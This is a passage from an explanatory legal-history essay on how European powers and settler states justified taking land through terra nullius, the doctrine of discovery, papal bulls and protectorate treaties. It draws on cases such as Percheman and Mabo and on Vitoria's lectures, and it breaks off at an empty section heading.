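# Terra nullius, the doctrine of discovery and protectorate treaties: how law turned conquest into title

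## What does it mean to take land lawfully?

Between the fifteenth and twentieth centuries, European states and the settler governments that followed them took most of the inhabited land outside Europe. They took much of it by force, but seldom by force alone. Governments obtained grants from popes, signed treaties with local rulers, issued proclamations, set up land courts and wrote separate legal codes for the peoples they governed. The best-known legal devices are terra nullius, the doctrine of discovery and the protectorate treaty. Terra nullius means land that belongs to no one and is therefore open to the first state to occupy it. Under the doctrine of discovery, the first European power to find a territory gained a claim to it against other European powers. In a protectorate treaty, a ruler gave a foreign state control of his external relations and in theory kept control of everything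 else.

European powers used different legal devices to take land in different places and periods. Portugal and Spain relied on papal bulls, formal grants made by Nicholas V to Portugal in 1452 and 1455 and by Alexander VI to Spain in 1493. The two crowns redrew the line between them in the Treaty of Tordesillas in 1494. France and England, which denied that a pope could give land away, relied on royal charters, symbolic acts of possession and actual settlement. In North America colonists also bought land from Native nations, until in 1823 the US Supreme Court ruled that discovery limited what those nations could sell. Britain settled New South Wales from 1788 without a treaty. It signed one in New Zealand in 1840, and from 1865 a Native Land Court there turned Māori customary holdings into titles that their owners could sell. In Africa, between about 1870 and 1914, European powers mostly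 used treaties of cession and protection. France governed its colonial subjects under a separate penal regime, which it put into statute in Algeria in 1881 and later extended to other colonies.

### Sovereignty and property

A government that takes land may be taking sovereignty or property. Sovereignty, which lawyers also call imperium, is the right to govern a territory and make its law. Property, or dominium, is ownership of land or goods. The French state, for example, has sovereignty over every house in Lyon but owns very few of them. Title is the legal ground on which someone claims either sovereignty or property.

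A parcel in Florida shows why the difference matters. In December 1815 Juan Percheman, a junior officer of dragoons in the Spanish garrison at St Augustine, asked the governor of East Florida for 2,000 acres beside the St John's River as a reward for his service during the invasion of 1812 and 1813. Four days later the governor granted them "in absolute property". In February 1819 Spain ceded Florida to the United States. American land commissioners rejected Percheman's claim, complaining that they had seen no survey, but Chief Justice John Marshall upheld it in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Percheman*, decided in 1833. Marshall reasoned that a king can cede only what belongs to him, and the Spanish crown no longer owned the land it had given away. The treaty contained a clause protecting earlier grants, but Marshall thought that the owners would have been just as safe without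 it, because even a conqueror ordinarily displaces the old sovereign and leaves private property rights intact.

Under a different rule, the new government would have acquired the same land when it acquired sovereignty. Queensland defended such a rule a century and a half later, in litigation over the Murray Islands in the Torres Strait. The Meriam people who lived there were gardeners, each with his own plot. Queensland annexed the islands on 1 August 1879, and its lawyers argued that the Crown became absolute owner of every plot on that day. In the High Court of Australia's *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* (1992), Justice Gerard Brennan wrote that, if this was right, the Queen had taken the gardens from people who did not know that anything had happened. The Court rejected Queensland's argument.

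A new sovereign can also leave people on their land but control whom they sell it to. Percheman had conveyed his tract to Francis Sanchez, though he later said the conveyance was conditional. If the seller had been a Native nation, American courts would not have protected Sanchez's title. According to the headnote of *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), which Open Casebook reprints, titles that private individuals had obtained from Indian nations north-west of the Ohio in 1773 and 1775 "cannot be recognised" in the courts of the United States. Lawyers call the government's exclusive right to buy Native land "pre-emption". Owners who may sell to only one buyer can still use their land, but they have little say over its price.

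According to the German jurist Carl Schmitt, writing in 1950, a state that took land could choose how to treat existing property rights. It could ignore native property and declare itself sole owner, take over the chiefs' rights, hold the land as a public trustee, or leave existing uses alone and simply rule over them. The legal historian van der Linden (2017), who presents this list at the start of *The Acquisition of Africa (1870–1914)*, thinks the powers were less free to choose, at least in Africa, since many of the treaties they signed there expressly left private land rights untouched.

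### How a state became sovereign

All this concerns what happens to owners after the sovereign changes. A separate body of rules governed how a state became sovereign. Lawyers traditionally listed four main ways, and *How to Prove Title to Territory* (McHugo, 1998) sets out what each required.

Cession is transfer by agreement, usually a treaty. It required a reasonably clear text and a party with something to transfer, but a treaty that a state signed after defeat, or under pressure from a stronger neighbour, still passed good title. Conquest gave title only once the war was over and the victor had completely subdued the territory. In practice the victor often obtained a treaty from the loser as well, and the acquisition was recorded as a cession. Occupation applied to land under no sovereign, and it required a state to take possession, intend to keep it, and show some actual authority there.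 The amount of authority required depended on the place, so a flag and an occasional visit might be enough for a barren island but not for a populous coast. Under prescription, a state that openly acted as sovereign over another's territory for long enough, without protest, gained title even if its original claim was defective.

Discovery fitted badly into this list. By the seventeenth century, McHugo explains, it gave only an "inchoate" or provisional title. The discoverer had a reasonable time to take possession, during which rivals were supposed to hold off. Conquest stopped being a lawful way to acquire land with the United Nations Charter of 1945 at the latest, but older conquests remain valid because lawyers judge an acquisition by the rules of its own day.

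Tribunals and foreign ministers used these rules to decide which of two states had the better claim to a territory. The result was nothing like an entry in a land registry. The dispute over St Lucia shows how this comparison could leave out the people already living there. English settlers arrived in 1639, and the islanders killed them the following year. French settlers came in 1650 and held on against repeated attempts to drive them out. In the negotiations before the Treaty of Utrecht of 1713, France argued that England had abandoned the island after 1640, so it became French as soon as Frenchmen seized it. England replied that it had always meant to return. According to McHugo, France had the better of the argument. Neither side treated the islanders as possible owners, although they had ended one settlement and very nearly the other.

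How Britain acquired a territory also decided what law applied there. William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries* were the standard eighteenth-century account of English law, wrote that a conquered or ceded country kept its existing laws until the king changed them. In an uninhabited country that English subjects settled, English law applied at once, since there was no other. English judges had accepted in 1608, after the conquest of Ireland, that inhabitants whom the conqueror left in possession of their land kept good title without a new grant. But when Britain classed an inhabited country as "settled", its lawyers treated it as if it had no law and no owners. People whom Britain had never fought could therefore have weaker legal rights than people whom it had defeated.

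### Who the claim was for

A claim to land is always a claim against somebody, and colonial governments had three quite different audiences to satisfy.

Colonial governments usually aimed their legal arguments first at rival powers. Van der Linden describes the African treaties as "receipts" that European governments collected from African rulers largely to show to other European governments, which had little interest in what the rulers had understood or wanted. McHugo notes that a treaty could hold against competing colonial powers even if the ruler had practically signed it at gunpoint. Governments also changed their arguments to suit their needs. In 1894 France objected to a British lease of territory on the upper Nile because Egypt, though driven out by the Mahdi's revolt nine years before, had never given up its claim. Four years later, when a French force was at Fashoda in the same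 region, France argued that Egypt had abandoned the area and that it belonged to no one.

The coloniser's own subjects and courts also mattered. Settlers wanted titles they could sell and leave to their children, and governments wanted to be the source of those titles. Judges in British territories would not ask whether the Crown had acquired a colony properly, because they regarded annexation as an act of state beyond their jurisdiction. But they would decide its legal consequences, including who owned what land. The Meriam plaintiffs eventually won on this basis, conceding that Queensland's annexation was valid and disputing only its effect on their rights to their gardens.

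The people living on the land were the third audience, and often nobody addressed them. The proclamation that brought the Murray Islands into Queensland was made in Brisbane. Brennan assumed that the Meriam had not heard of it and would not have grasped its significance if they had. A claim accepted by one audience often failed with another. A document that kept Germany out of a stretch of African coast did not show that anyone living there had agreed to be governed. The deeds that private purchasers obtained from Native sellers in 1773 and 1775 were worthless in an American court.

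Whether the inhabitants had any legal standing depended partly on what lawyers took law to be. Natural law consists of rules that bind all peoples by reason, whether or not any state has enacted them. On this view, a people outside Europe has rights that a European king can violate. Blackstone drew on this idea when he wondered whether "driving out or massacring the innocent and defenceless natives" of peopled countries was consistent with nature, reason or Christianity. But Emer de Vattel, the Swiss jurist whose *Law of Nations* appeared in 1758, used natural law to defend taking land. He argued that because people have a duty to cultivate the earth, Europeans could occupy land that its inhabitants left untilled.

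Positivism, in international law, is the view that only rules accepted by recognised states are law. It gained ground in the nineteenth century and excluded most non-European peoples, because the states already recognised decided which others to recognise. John Westlake, an English positivist writing in 1894, accepted that outsiders kept their moral rights but held that these had not become legal rights and hardly could. Van der Linden warns against too neat a chronology, because few leading jurists of the period gave up natural law entirely, and their governments went on making treaties with African rulers whom the theory placed outside the law. She treats this practice as better evidence of the law than the textbooks. It is at least evidence that the powers found it useful to act as if African rulers had something to transfer.

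### Radical title and the puzzle

English legal theory also connects sovereignty to land. It treats every landholder as holding "of" the Crown, directly or through an intermediate lord, as if the Crown had once owned the whole country and given it out. Blackstone called this supposition a mere fiction. When Britain acquired colonies, its lawyers applied the theory there, which required the Crown to have a title from which to make grants. They called this underlying title to all land in a colony "radical title".

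Judges have disagreed about how much radical title gives the Crown. Sir Alfred Stephen, chief justice of New South Wales, took a very broad view in 1847, in a dispute between the Crown and a colonist. He conceded that the Crown's original ownership was generally a fiction in England, but held that in a newly discovered country settled by British subjects, the Crown's possession of the waste lands was "no fiction", because they had no other proprietor. Brennan took a much narrower view in 1992, holding that radical title let the Crown grant land, or take unallotted land for its own purposes, but did not by itself make the Crown the owner of land that people already occupied.

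Even the smaller version leaves the government with the power to extinguish native title (indigenous land rights that a later state's courts recognise). According to the Parliament of Australia's *‘Just terms’, native title and the territories*, the Commonwealth recently argued that native title was "inherently susceptible" to that power, so extinguishing it took no property and required no compensation. The High Court rejected this argument on 12 March 2025. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commonwealth v Yunupingu and compensation for native title* (2025) explains that native title is property, and that its holders can claim compensation on just terms if the Commonwealth takes it.

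Stephen's concession that an Englishman's title did not really depend on any royal grant points to a puzzle that runs through the whole history. Private owners in Europe had become harder to dispossess. William I had redistributed much of England after 1066, but by 1833 Marshall could write that a general confiscation of private property after a conquest would outrage the whole civilised world. (The improvement was uneven even in England, where enclosure acts were extinguishing commoners' customary rights in the same decades.) Yet Marshall had also written *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, ten years before he confirmed Percheman's title to 2,000 acres in Florida. In Percheman's case he put the territory at nearly thirty million acres, of which Spain and its predecessors had probably granted about three million to individuals, and he treated the rest as vacant land to be sold, although Seminole communities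 were living on part of it.

One explanation, given by Schmitt, is that the state taking the land had to respect existing rights in the soil only if they were connected with the private property of someone from a "civilized" state. This fits Percheman, a Spanish officer, and the Native sellers in *Johnson*. It fits the British colonies less well, because annexation made the inhabitants British subjects and, in theory, gave them the same protection as any other subject. The Meriam became British subjects in 1879 and, by Queensland's argument, lost their gardens at the same moment.

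Judges sometimes gave a plainer reason. In 1918 the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for the British colonies, considered an argument that Africans in Southern Rhodesia still owned the land that neither the Crown nor its chartered company had granted away. The court answered that maintaining such rights was "fatally inconsistent with white settlement of the country", and that white settlement had been the aim of the whole undertaking.

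## How did papal grants and discovery settle claims between European powers?

By the early fifteenth century Portugal and Castile, the larger of the two kingdoms that later made up Spain, were competing for islands and trade off West Africa. Both had Catholic kings, and both asked the pope for support.

Canon lawyers had long argued about what a pope could do with land that non-Christians held. Pope Innocent IV, himself a canon lawyer, wrote in the 1240s that non-Christians had a natural right to own property and govern themselves. But he also thought a pope was responsible for every soul on earth, and so could send a Christian army against people who broke natural law or kept missionaries out. His pupil Hostiensis replied that non-Christians had lost these rights at the birth of Christ. The Council of Constance (1414–18) sided with Innocent in a dispute over pagan Lithuania. *Doctrines of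 Discovery* (Lind 2020) finds that the lawyers who drafted the later papal bulls avoided mentioning these rights when the land lay outside Europe.

In an early case, Portugal and Castile both claimed the Canary Islands, and in 1434 Eugenius IV banned all Christians from them. King Duarte of Portugal protested that he was conquering the islands for the good of the inhabitants' souls and had nothing to gain there. Two years later the pope let Portugal manage the islands on the Church's behalf, on condition that it converted the inhabitants.

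### From Dum Diversas to Tordesillas

In the 1452 bull *Dum Diversas*, Pope Nicholas V gave Afonso V of Portugal permission to invade and subdue Muslims and pagans, take their kingdoms and goods, and reduce them to "perpetual slavery". Afonso had answered a papal call for help against the Turks, and Nicholas wrote in the language of a crusade. He defined the enemy by religion, wherever they lived, so other Christian kings could not tell from the bull which coasts were closed to them.

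In 1454 a Portuguese squadron intercepted ships from Seville and Cádiz returning from trade along the African coast, and captured one with its crew and cargo. Castile threatened war, and Afonso appealed to the pope. In January 1455 Nicholas issued *Romanus Pontifex*, which repeated the earlier permission and added a monopoly. Under the bull, all lands that Portugal had acquired or would acquire south of Cape Bojador belonged to Afonso and his successors. Other Christians could not sail, trade or fish there without a Portuguese licence, on pain of excommunication. That October Afonso presented the bull in Lisbon cathedral to representatives of foreign merchants, whom he most needed to keep out.

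In the 1479 Treaty of Alcáçovas, Portugal and Castile agreed that Castile would keep the Canaries. Portugal's king understood the treaty to give Portugal everything south of them. When a storm drove Columbus into Lisbon in March 1493, John II of Portugal told him that his voyage had broken this treaty. Ferdinand and Isabella turned to Pope Alexander VI, who had reason to help them because he was a Spaniard and was in a territorial dispute with Ferdinand's cousin, the king of Naples.

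Alexander issued four bulls in five months. In the first, *Inter caetera* of 3 May 1493, he granted Spain the lands Columbus had found and any that it might find later, with "free power, authority, and jurisdiction of every kind". In *Eximiae devotionis*, dated the same day, he gave Spain the privileges there that Portugal enjoyed in Africa. Both sides found the first bull too vague. On 4 May he issued another *Inter caetera*, which drew a line from pole to pole, 100 leagues (500 to 600 kilometres) west and south of the Azores and the Cape Verde Islands, and granted Spain the lands beyond it. The wording was faulty, since no land can lie south of a line that reaches the South Pole, and the two island groups are on different meridians.

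The grant did not cover land that another Christian king or prince possessed by 1 January 1493, the cut-off date given in *The International Law of Discovery, Indigenous Peoples, and Chile* (Miller, LeSage and López Escarcena, 2011). In September, in *Dudum siquidem*, Alexander made clear that a ruler had no claim to land in Spain's area that his sailors had found but not actually taken possession of. Possession therefore protected a Christian ruler's land from the grant, but not a non-Christian ruler's, however long his people had lived there. In 1493 the papacy was already giving possession more weight than discovery.

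John II negotiated directly with Spain rather than contest the bulls in Rome, where Spain had more influence. He held the Azores and Madeira, which put his ships close to the route between Spain and the Caribbean. The two crowns agreed at Tordesillas on 7 June 1494 to move the line to 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Portugal would get new lands east of the line, which later gave it a claim to Brazil, and Spain would get those to the west. The treaty bound only Spain and Portugal. The two crowns evidently thought the pope's line was open to negotiation, since they moved it only a year after he drew it.

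Neither the papal bull nor the Treaty of Tordesillas drew a line on the other side of the globe, where Spain and Portugal both claimed the Moluccas, the spice islands of what is now Indonesia. Portugal had arrived first, but Charles V of Spain argued in 1523 that "that which was not taken or possessed could not be said to be found". His own claim to the Americas rested partly on a papal grant of lands no European had yet seen. In 1529 the two crowns extended the Tordesillas line into the Pacific by the Treaty of Saragossa.

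### What had the pope given?

Lawyers disagreed from the start about what Alexander had meant to transfer. The Spanish crown took the widest view, that he had made it sovereign over everything beyond the line. Ferdinand, Isabella and Charles V all cited papal "donation" as the basis of their title. On a narrower view, Alexander had only promised that whatever Spain later occupied would lawfully be Spanish.

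Others thought Alexander VI had granted a fief, which is land that a vassal holds from a lord in return for service or payment. There was a precedent in Ireland. In 1155 Adrian IV had approved Henry II's plan to invade it, noting Henry's offer to pay St Peter a penny a year from every house. A king who held America as a fief would have the pope as his overlord, which Ferdinand did not want.

Alexander had also assigned Spain the work of conversion, and some read the whole grant as an exclusive mission, with only as much political power as the mission required. The Dominican theologian Francisco de Vitoria denied that discovery or a papal gift could take the Indians' land, but he accepted that a pope could reserve preaching, and even trade, to one Christian ruler.

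The wording supports more than one of these readings, and for some years Spain had little need to choose between them. Then Dominican friars began arriving on Hispaniola in 1510. They saw Spanish settlers working the inhabitants to death and questioned whether the king had any right to be there. According to Miller and colleagues, Ferdinand ordered that the friars be shown the bulls "by which we hold these islands". He also convened a council of theologians and lawyers, which found in his favour.

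The papal bulls gave Spain an argument against Portugal, but a weaker one against the friars, because under Innocent IV's theory non-Christians kept their land and rulers until they did something to forfeit them. Juan López de Palacios Rubios, a royal lawyer on the council, accepted that theory. In 1513 Ferdinand asked the council for rules to govern future conquests, and historians credit Palacios Rubios with the text it produced, the Requerimiento, or "requirement".

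Spanish commanders had to read the Requerimiento aloud to the inhabitants before they could lawfully attack. It stated that the pope had donated the inhabitants' territory to Spain. The inhabitants had a short time to consider whether to acknowledge the Church and the Spanish king and admit priests. If they refused or "maliciously" delayed, the Spanish could make war on them, enslave them and take their goods, and the inhabitants would be to blame for any harm.

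A just war had to answer a wrong, and people who had never heard of Spain had not committed one. Once the Requerimiento had been read to them, they were either subjects of the Spanish king or people who had rejected a lawful demand. The reading itself had the legal effect, so it mattered little whether anyone understood the Spanish. The historian Anthony Pagden called the Requerimiento "surely the crassest example of legalism in modern European history". Some commanders read the text to the forest at night or to an empty shore, and others shouted it as a war cry during the attack. Miller and colleagues suppose that these men feared the inhabitants might accept and deprive them of plunder. The commanders may equally have wanted to surprise a village without breaking the rule. In either case they thought the reading worth doing, presumably because someone in Spain might ask whether they had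 done it.

### England and France reject the line

England and France were also Catholic in 1493, and their kings risked excommunication if they trespassed on Spain's grant. English lawyers argued that Henry VII could respect the bulls by claiming only land that no other Christian prince had discovered. In March 1496 Henry gave the navigator John Cabot a patent to look for lands "unknown to all Christians". This reading of the bulls was generous to England, since Alexander had granted Spain the lands still to be discovered as well as those already found.

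Elizabeth I, a Protestant, had less need of such arguments. She rejected the papal grants and held that discovery alone "cannot confer property". English patents now barred explorers only from land that a Christian prince possessed. France, which remained Catholic, took much the same position. In negotiations with Spain in 1559, it would not agree to keep Frenchmen out of places that Spain or Portugal had discovered but did not control. Lind notes that the French did not question the pope's spiritual authority over the whole world but ignored his grants of land.

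England and France therefore disputed who could take land overseas and how, but both still held that only a Christian ruler's possession counted against a newcomer's claim. Lind similarly argues that European monarchs in general objected to a pope giving the world to two of their rivals, but seldom to the assumption that the land of distant non-Christians was available to take.

An explorer without a papal grant needed another way to show that he had arrived first. The Portuguese set up stone crosses along the West African coast. In 1513 Vasco Núñez de Balboa reached the Pacific and claimed the entire ocean and all adjoining lands for Spain. A priest sang the *Te Deum*, and the men built a stone monument and cut crosses into the trees. In 1642 the Dutch told an explorer to put up posts and plates. In 1749 a French expedition buried small lead plates in the Ohio valley to renew a claim that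 France dated to the previous century.

Jurists did not think much of these rituals. Hugo Grotius, the Dutch lawyer whose books helped to found modern international law, wrote in the early seventeenth century that discovery meant seizing a thing, not merely seeing it. Vattel called a monument left on a transient visit an "empty ceremony". Later scholars have disagreed about whether governments accepted a symbolic taking as enough for legal title. Friedrich von der Heydte concluded in 1935 that states almost never did, but James Simsarian found in 1938 that England, France and Spain sometimes had over several centuries.

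A ceremony was most useful as evidence. Philip II's law of 1573 required Spanish discoverers to perform the proper solemnities when they landed and obtain public testimony that Spain could later use as proof. Philip also relied on physical occupation, refusing to approve new expeditions until Spaniards had settled the lands already discovered and ordering forts in the Straits of Magellan. In its dispute with France over Florida, Spain cited the papal bull, the Tordesillas line, its priority in discovery and its colonies together.

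Other governments were just as flexible. England told Spain that discovery was not enough without possession, but for centuries it cited Cabot's voyages against other rivals, including Dutch and Swedish settlers on the North American coast. The Dutch answered that the English could not stop others from trading in countries where England had not taken possession, or obtained it "from the right owners".

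The eventual compromise, as McHugo describes it, was that discovery gave only a provisional, or "inchoate", title. An arbitrator applied this rule in 1928 to Palmas, an island between the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. The United States claimed the island as Spain's successor, arguing that Spain had discovered it. The arbitrator held that discovery without occupation had given Spain only an inchoate title, and awarded the island to the Netherlands, which had exercised authority there.

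### One doctrine or several?

Miller and colleagues treat all this as the history of a single doctrine of discovery, an international law that European states developed from the Crusades onwards and used against indigenous peoples on every continent. They divide the doctrine into ten elements, following a list Robert J. Miller published in 2006.

Some elements of the doctrine of discovery regulated competition between Europeans. First discovery and actual occupancy together form the rule that the Palmas arbitrator applied. Contiguity extended a claim to surrounding land, as far as the midpoint between two rival settlements, or over the whole basin of a river whose mouth the claimant had found. Pre-emption barred rival Europeans from buying the land. Two more elements describe the rights the inhabitants kept. Under "native title" they could occupy and use their land indefinitely but sell it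 only to the discoverer, and under "limited sovereign and commercial rights" they could deal with no other European power.

The remaining four are closer to justifications. Terra nullius let Europeans treat land as empty if its inhabitants did not use it in a way European law approved. Europeans cited Christianity and civilisation to rank themselves above Indigenous peoples. Conquest covered both victory in a just war and the rights Europeans claimed merely by arriving.

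Lind thinks there was never a single doctrine of discovery. He traces the idea of one to Felix Cohen, the lawyer who organised US federal Indian law in the 1940s and believed American judges had inherited their rules from Vitoria. Lind finds four separate doctrines. The papal doctrine allowed Christian rulers to take the land of unbelievers. The natural-law doctrine, which Vitoria began, held that discovery by itself gave title only to land that was actually unoccupied. Chief Justice Marshall's doctrine, in *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, gave the discoverer the ultimate title to occupied land but left its inhabitants a right to use it. The fourth doctrine, which Lind attributes to the British in Australia, left the inhabitants no rights.

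The documents mostly support Lind. Nicholas V let Afonso seize everything that African pagans owned, and a king with that power did not need pre-emption, the exclusive right to buy a people's property. Miller and his co-authors concede that their ten elements come mainly from English and American law, and they cite Pagden's view that Spain and Portugal, with papal charters to rely on, did not base their claims on terra nullius. Vitoria and Grotius disputed that indigenous peoples lost property and sovereignty on discovery, although Miller and his co-authors write that Europeans never disagreed about this. The Dutch reference to "right owners" suggests that a colonising power could dispute it too, at least when it wanted to trade in a rival's territory.

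But Miller and his colleagues are right that governments with incompatible theories shared an assumption. Popes, Spanish kings and English monarchs all asked whether another Christian ruler was there first, and none of them treated a non-Christian ruler's possession as decisive.

The disagreement has practical consequences. Miller and colleagues want every settler state to admit that it used the doctrine and to remove what remains of the doctrine from its law. If there was one doctrine and it began with the bulls, then the Vatican's repudiation of it in 2023 bears on the basis of land law in the United States and Australia. Lind argues that a claimant has to identify the rule under which a particular people lost its land, as the judges did in *Mabo*, because peoples lost different things under different rules. On his account, withdrawing the bulls would not by itself alter an American title,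 since Marshall's rule never depended on a papal grant.

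## Why did Spanish theologians say the Indians owned their land, and still allow war?

The Dominicans who challenged Ferdinand's right to Hispaniola had colleagues teaching in Spain. The most influential was Francisco de Vitoria, who held the senior chair of theology at Salamanca. In 1534, after Pizarro's men had captured and killed the Inca ruler Atahualpa, Vitoria told a fellow friar that his blood froze at any mention of the Indies. Five years later he lectured on whether Spain had a right to rule there. In that lecture, *The First Relectio* (better known as *De Indis*, "On the Indians"), he argued that lawyers could not settle the matter alone, because the Indians had not been subject to any human law that Spanish lawyers could cite. Theologians therefore had to judge the case by divine law.

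### True owners

Vitoria began by noting that the Indians were peacefully holding their goods and governing their lands when the Spaniards arrived, so they counted as owners until someone showed otherwise. He could think of only three possible grounds for denying their ownership: sin, unbelief and lack of reason.

Vitoria could easily reject the argument that sin prevented the Indians from owning land, because the Council of Constance had already condemned the English theologian John Wycliffe for teaching that nobody in mortal sin could own property. He could also reject the argument that unbelief prevented it, since Christians accepted that Jews and Muslims owned what they had. Vitoria thought that even a heretic, whose property the law confiscated, remained its owner in conscience until a court condemned him, so a Catholic could buy land from a Lutheran in Germany.

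Vitoria argued that owning property depends on being able to suffer a wrong, not on being able to reason. Keeping a wolf from its prey does not wrong the wolf, but a guardian who robs a small child wrongs the child, so children can own property before they can reason. The Indians could reason anyway, since they had magistrates, marriage, laws, workshops and a system of exchange. If they seemed stupid, Vitoria blamed their upbringing, and he remarked that many Spanish peasants seemed little better. He took Aristotle's claim that some people are slaves by nature to mean that they need guidance, which gives nobody a right to seize their property.

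He then rejected seven titles that Spain might claim. He argued that the emperor was not lord of the world. Even the lawyers who called him that meant he had jurisdiction over the world, not ownership of it, so he could not give away the Indians' towns or estates. The pope had worldly power only where his spiritual duties required it, and no spiritual authority over people outside the Church. Even if the pope had been lord of the world, the lordship would have belonged to his office, so the next pope could have cancelled any gift of it.

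Since the land had owners, discovery by itself no more justified taking it than "if it had been they who had discovered us".

Vitoria also answered the argument behind the Requerimiento. Its defenders conceded that Spain could not make war on the Indians for rejecting Christ, because nobody could prove the faith to them by natural reason. Vitoria thought it absurd that Spain could then attack them for rejecting the pope, Christ's deputy. He argued that just announcing Christianity to the Indians did not oblige them to believe it. If Muslims had arrived at the same time and announced their own religion, the Indians would have had no way to tell which was true. Vitoria had heard of no miracles in America, only of "many scandals and cruel crimes and acts of impiety".

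Some Indians had apparently agreed to accept the Spanish king. Vitoria gave their agreement little weight, because they were frightened, the men asking were armed, and they may not have understood the question. He added that a people could not replace its rulers without good cause, and that the rulers could not accept a new prince without the people's consent. He also rejected the remaining titles, which rested on the Indians' sins against nature and on a special gift from God.

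### How a refusal to trade could end in conquest

Vitoria next listed seven or eight titles by which Spain might lawfully have come to rule the Indians. The first began with a right to travel. He argued that the earth had once been common to all, and that the peoples who divided it never meant to end free movement. France could not lawfully keep out harmless Spaniards, so neither could the Indians. He also reasoned that banishment is a punishment, so it would be unjust to expel visitors who had done nothing wrong.

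A right to trade followed. Spaniards could bring in goods that the Indians lacked and take away gold and silver, and Indian rulers could not forbid their subjects to deal with them. If the Indians allowed other foreigners to dig for gold or fish for pearls, they had to allow Spaniards to do the same. Gold in the ground that nobody had taken belonged to the first taker, as fish in the sea did, so a people could own its country without owning all the gold under it.

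If an Indian ruler closes his harbour to Spanish merchants, they must first reason with him and show that they come in peace. If he replies with force, they may defend themselves and build forts. He has also wronged them by denying them a right under the law of nations. A just war requires such a wrong, so they may go to war once their own king authorises it. If they still cannot live there safely, they may occupy the ruler's cities and subdue his people. If the people go on fighting, the Spaniards may treat them as treacherous enemies, seize their property, take them captive and replace their lords. Spain thus gains territory to which it had no claim when its merchants arrived.

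Vitoria required the visitors to be harmless, and he recognised that the Indians might reasonably fear armed strangers much more powerful than themselves. If they attacked out of that fear, the Spaniards could defend themselves but could not go on to plunder them or seize their cities, because the Indians were innocent. But he named no neutral judge to decide whether the visitors had been harmless or the fear reasonable, and the king who authorised the war ruled the people who wanted to trade.

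Preaching could lead to war in much the same way. The Indians were free to refuse conversion, but if their rulers obstructed missionaries or punished converts, Spain could use force. Vitoria also let the pope reserve trade to Spain for the sake of the mission. The pope could therefore take away a French merchant's natural right to trade in Mexico, although an Indian ruler could not.

Vitoria allowed Spain to intervene to save innocent people from human sacrifice, and to gain territory by fighting for an Indian ally. He admitted that trade could continue without conquest, as Portugal had shown elsewhere. But he concluded that because so many Indians had become Christians, the king could no longer lawfully abandon them, so Spain could stay even if its original claim was bad.

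### What the theologians changed

In November 1539 Charles V ordered the prior of Vitoria's convent to stop his friars from debating Spain's title and to collect what they had written about it.

Other Salamanca theologians were more sceptical than Vitoria. Domingo de Soto, who taught alongside him, said in a 1535 lecture that he did not know by what right Spain held its overseas empire. He later argued that Spaniards could not take gold from the Indians' country without permission, just as Frenchmen could not take it from Spain. Melchor Cano, who succeeded to Vitoria's chair in 1546, doubted that the right to travel was very relevant, because the Spaniards had come as conquerors, and nobody would call a conqueror like Alexander the Great a traveller.

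Before Vitoria lectured, Pope Paul III declared in the bull *Sublimis Deus*, of 2 June 1537, that the Indians were "truly men" and that nobody could deprive them of liberty or property, even if they were not Christians. A few days earlier he had issued a brief that excommunicated anyone who enslaved them. Charles complained that this infringed his control of the Church in America, and Paul withdrew the brief the following year. Defenders of the Indians went on quoting the bull, but there was no longer a penalty to enforce it.

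Charles's New Laws of 1542 went further on paper. They banned the enslavement of Indians and barred settlers from leaving their encomiendas, grants of Indian tribute and labour, to their heirs. Settlers in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy who had come to enforce the laws. Charles had given up the ban on inheritance before the viceroy was killed.

In 1550 Charles V suspended new conquests and called a panel of theologians and officials to Valladolid to hear two opponents. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a royal chronicler and translator of Aristotle who had never crossed the Atlantic, defended conquest. He argued that the Indians were naturally inferior and ought to obey their betters, and that war would punish idolatry, make preaching easier and save people from human sacrifice. Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican who had once held Indian labourers himself, replied that the Indians governed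 themselves well and that no one could convert them by force. He thought human sacrifice was an honest mistake about what people owe to God, and that a war to stop it would kill far more people than it saved.

Both men had to address the arguments of Vitoria, who had died in 1546. Sepúlveda claimed his support. Las Casas answered that Vitoria had stated his lawful titles conditionally, and had softened some of them to avoid offending the emperor's party. Las Casas's reading is fair, but by making this argument he conceded that Spain would have had a case if the conditions were met.

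The judges met again in 1551 and never gave a joint verdict. Sepúlveda could not get permission to print his book on the subject in Spain, but the Crown later resumed licensing expeditions. Philip II's ordinance of 1573 replaced the word "conquest" with "pacification" and required settlers to follow something close to Vitoria's sequence. They had to explain repeatedly that they came in peace and, if the inhabitants still refused them, settle anyway with no more force than necessary.

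An introduction to *De Indis* on the educational website Teaching American History attributes Vitoria's limited effect to distance, slow communication and the monarchy's need for colonial wealth. The need for wealth probably mattered most, since the Crown had already heard the objections and legislated on the encomiendas before it gave way.

### Was the right of commerce a licence for empire?

The legal scholar Antony Anghie, in *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* (2004), argues that Vitoria based empire on a law that bound all rational people, rather than on the pope's authority. On his reading, Vitoria recognised the Indians as rational so that this law would bind them too. The law's content came from Europe, and it made ordinary resistance to foreigners an offence that Spain could punish.

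Andrew Fitzmaurice, a historian of political thought, disagrees in *Sovereignty, Property and Empire, 1500–2000* (2014). He finds that the Salamanca theologians mainly used natural law to argue against dispossession, and that later readers have mistaken their critique of empire for a defence of it. In *Las bases ideológicas de la disputa sobre el dominium*, Pagden (2006) similarly finds that Vitoria and his successors saw no reason to doubt that the Indians lawfully possessed their lands.

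The lecture contains good evidence for Anghie's argument. Vitoria reasoned that if most of mankind had agreed not to drive strangers out, the rule would bind everyone "even though the rest of mankind objected thereto". The peoples of America could therefore be bound by a consensus nobody had asked them about. The rights were formally mutual, so an Indian merchant could have demanded entry to Seville, but the Indians had no ocean-going ships.

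Fitzmaurice's account fits the history of the sixteenth century better, though. The king tried to suppress the discussion, which he would hardly have done if he had found the lecture useful. Spain also did not base its rule on free trade. It kept foreign merchants out of America, and its 1680 compilation of colonial laws still listed the papal donation first among its titles to rule there. Vitoria had hedged his arguments from trade and travel, and the theologians closest to him attacked them.

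The right of commerce was more useful to others. Hugo Grotius, defending Dutch trade with the East Indies, accepted that refusing trade or safe passage could give just cause for war. Lind notes that Grotius suspected Spain of using this as a pretext, as did Alberico Gentili, an Italian Protestant who taught law at Oxford. Gentili wrote that the Spaniards had aimed "not at commerce, but at dominion". Both men still accepted the principle. The German jurist Samuel Pufendorf challenged it in 1672, arguing that a people was entitled to ask how many strangers were coming and what they wanted before letting them in. This seems the right objection to Vitoria, who required a people to admit merchants before it could know whether they were harmless.

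### Land that nobody seems to use

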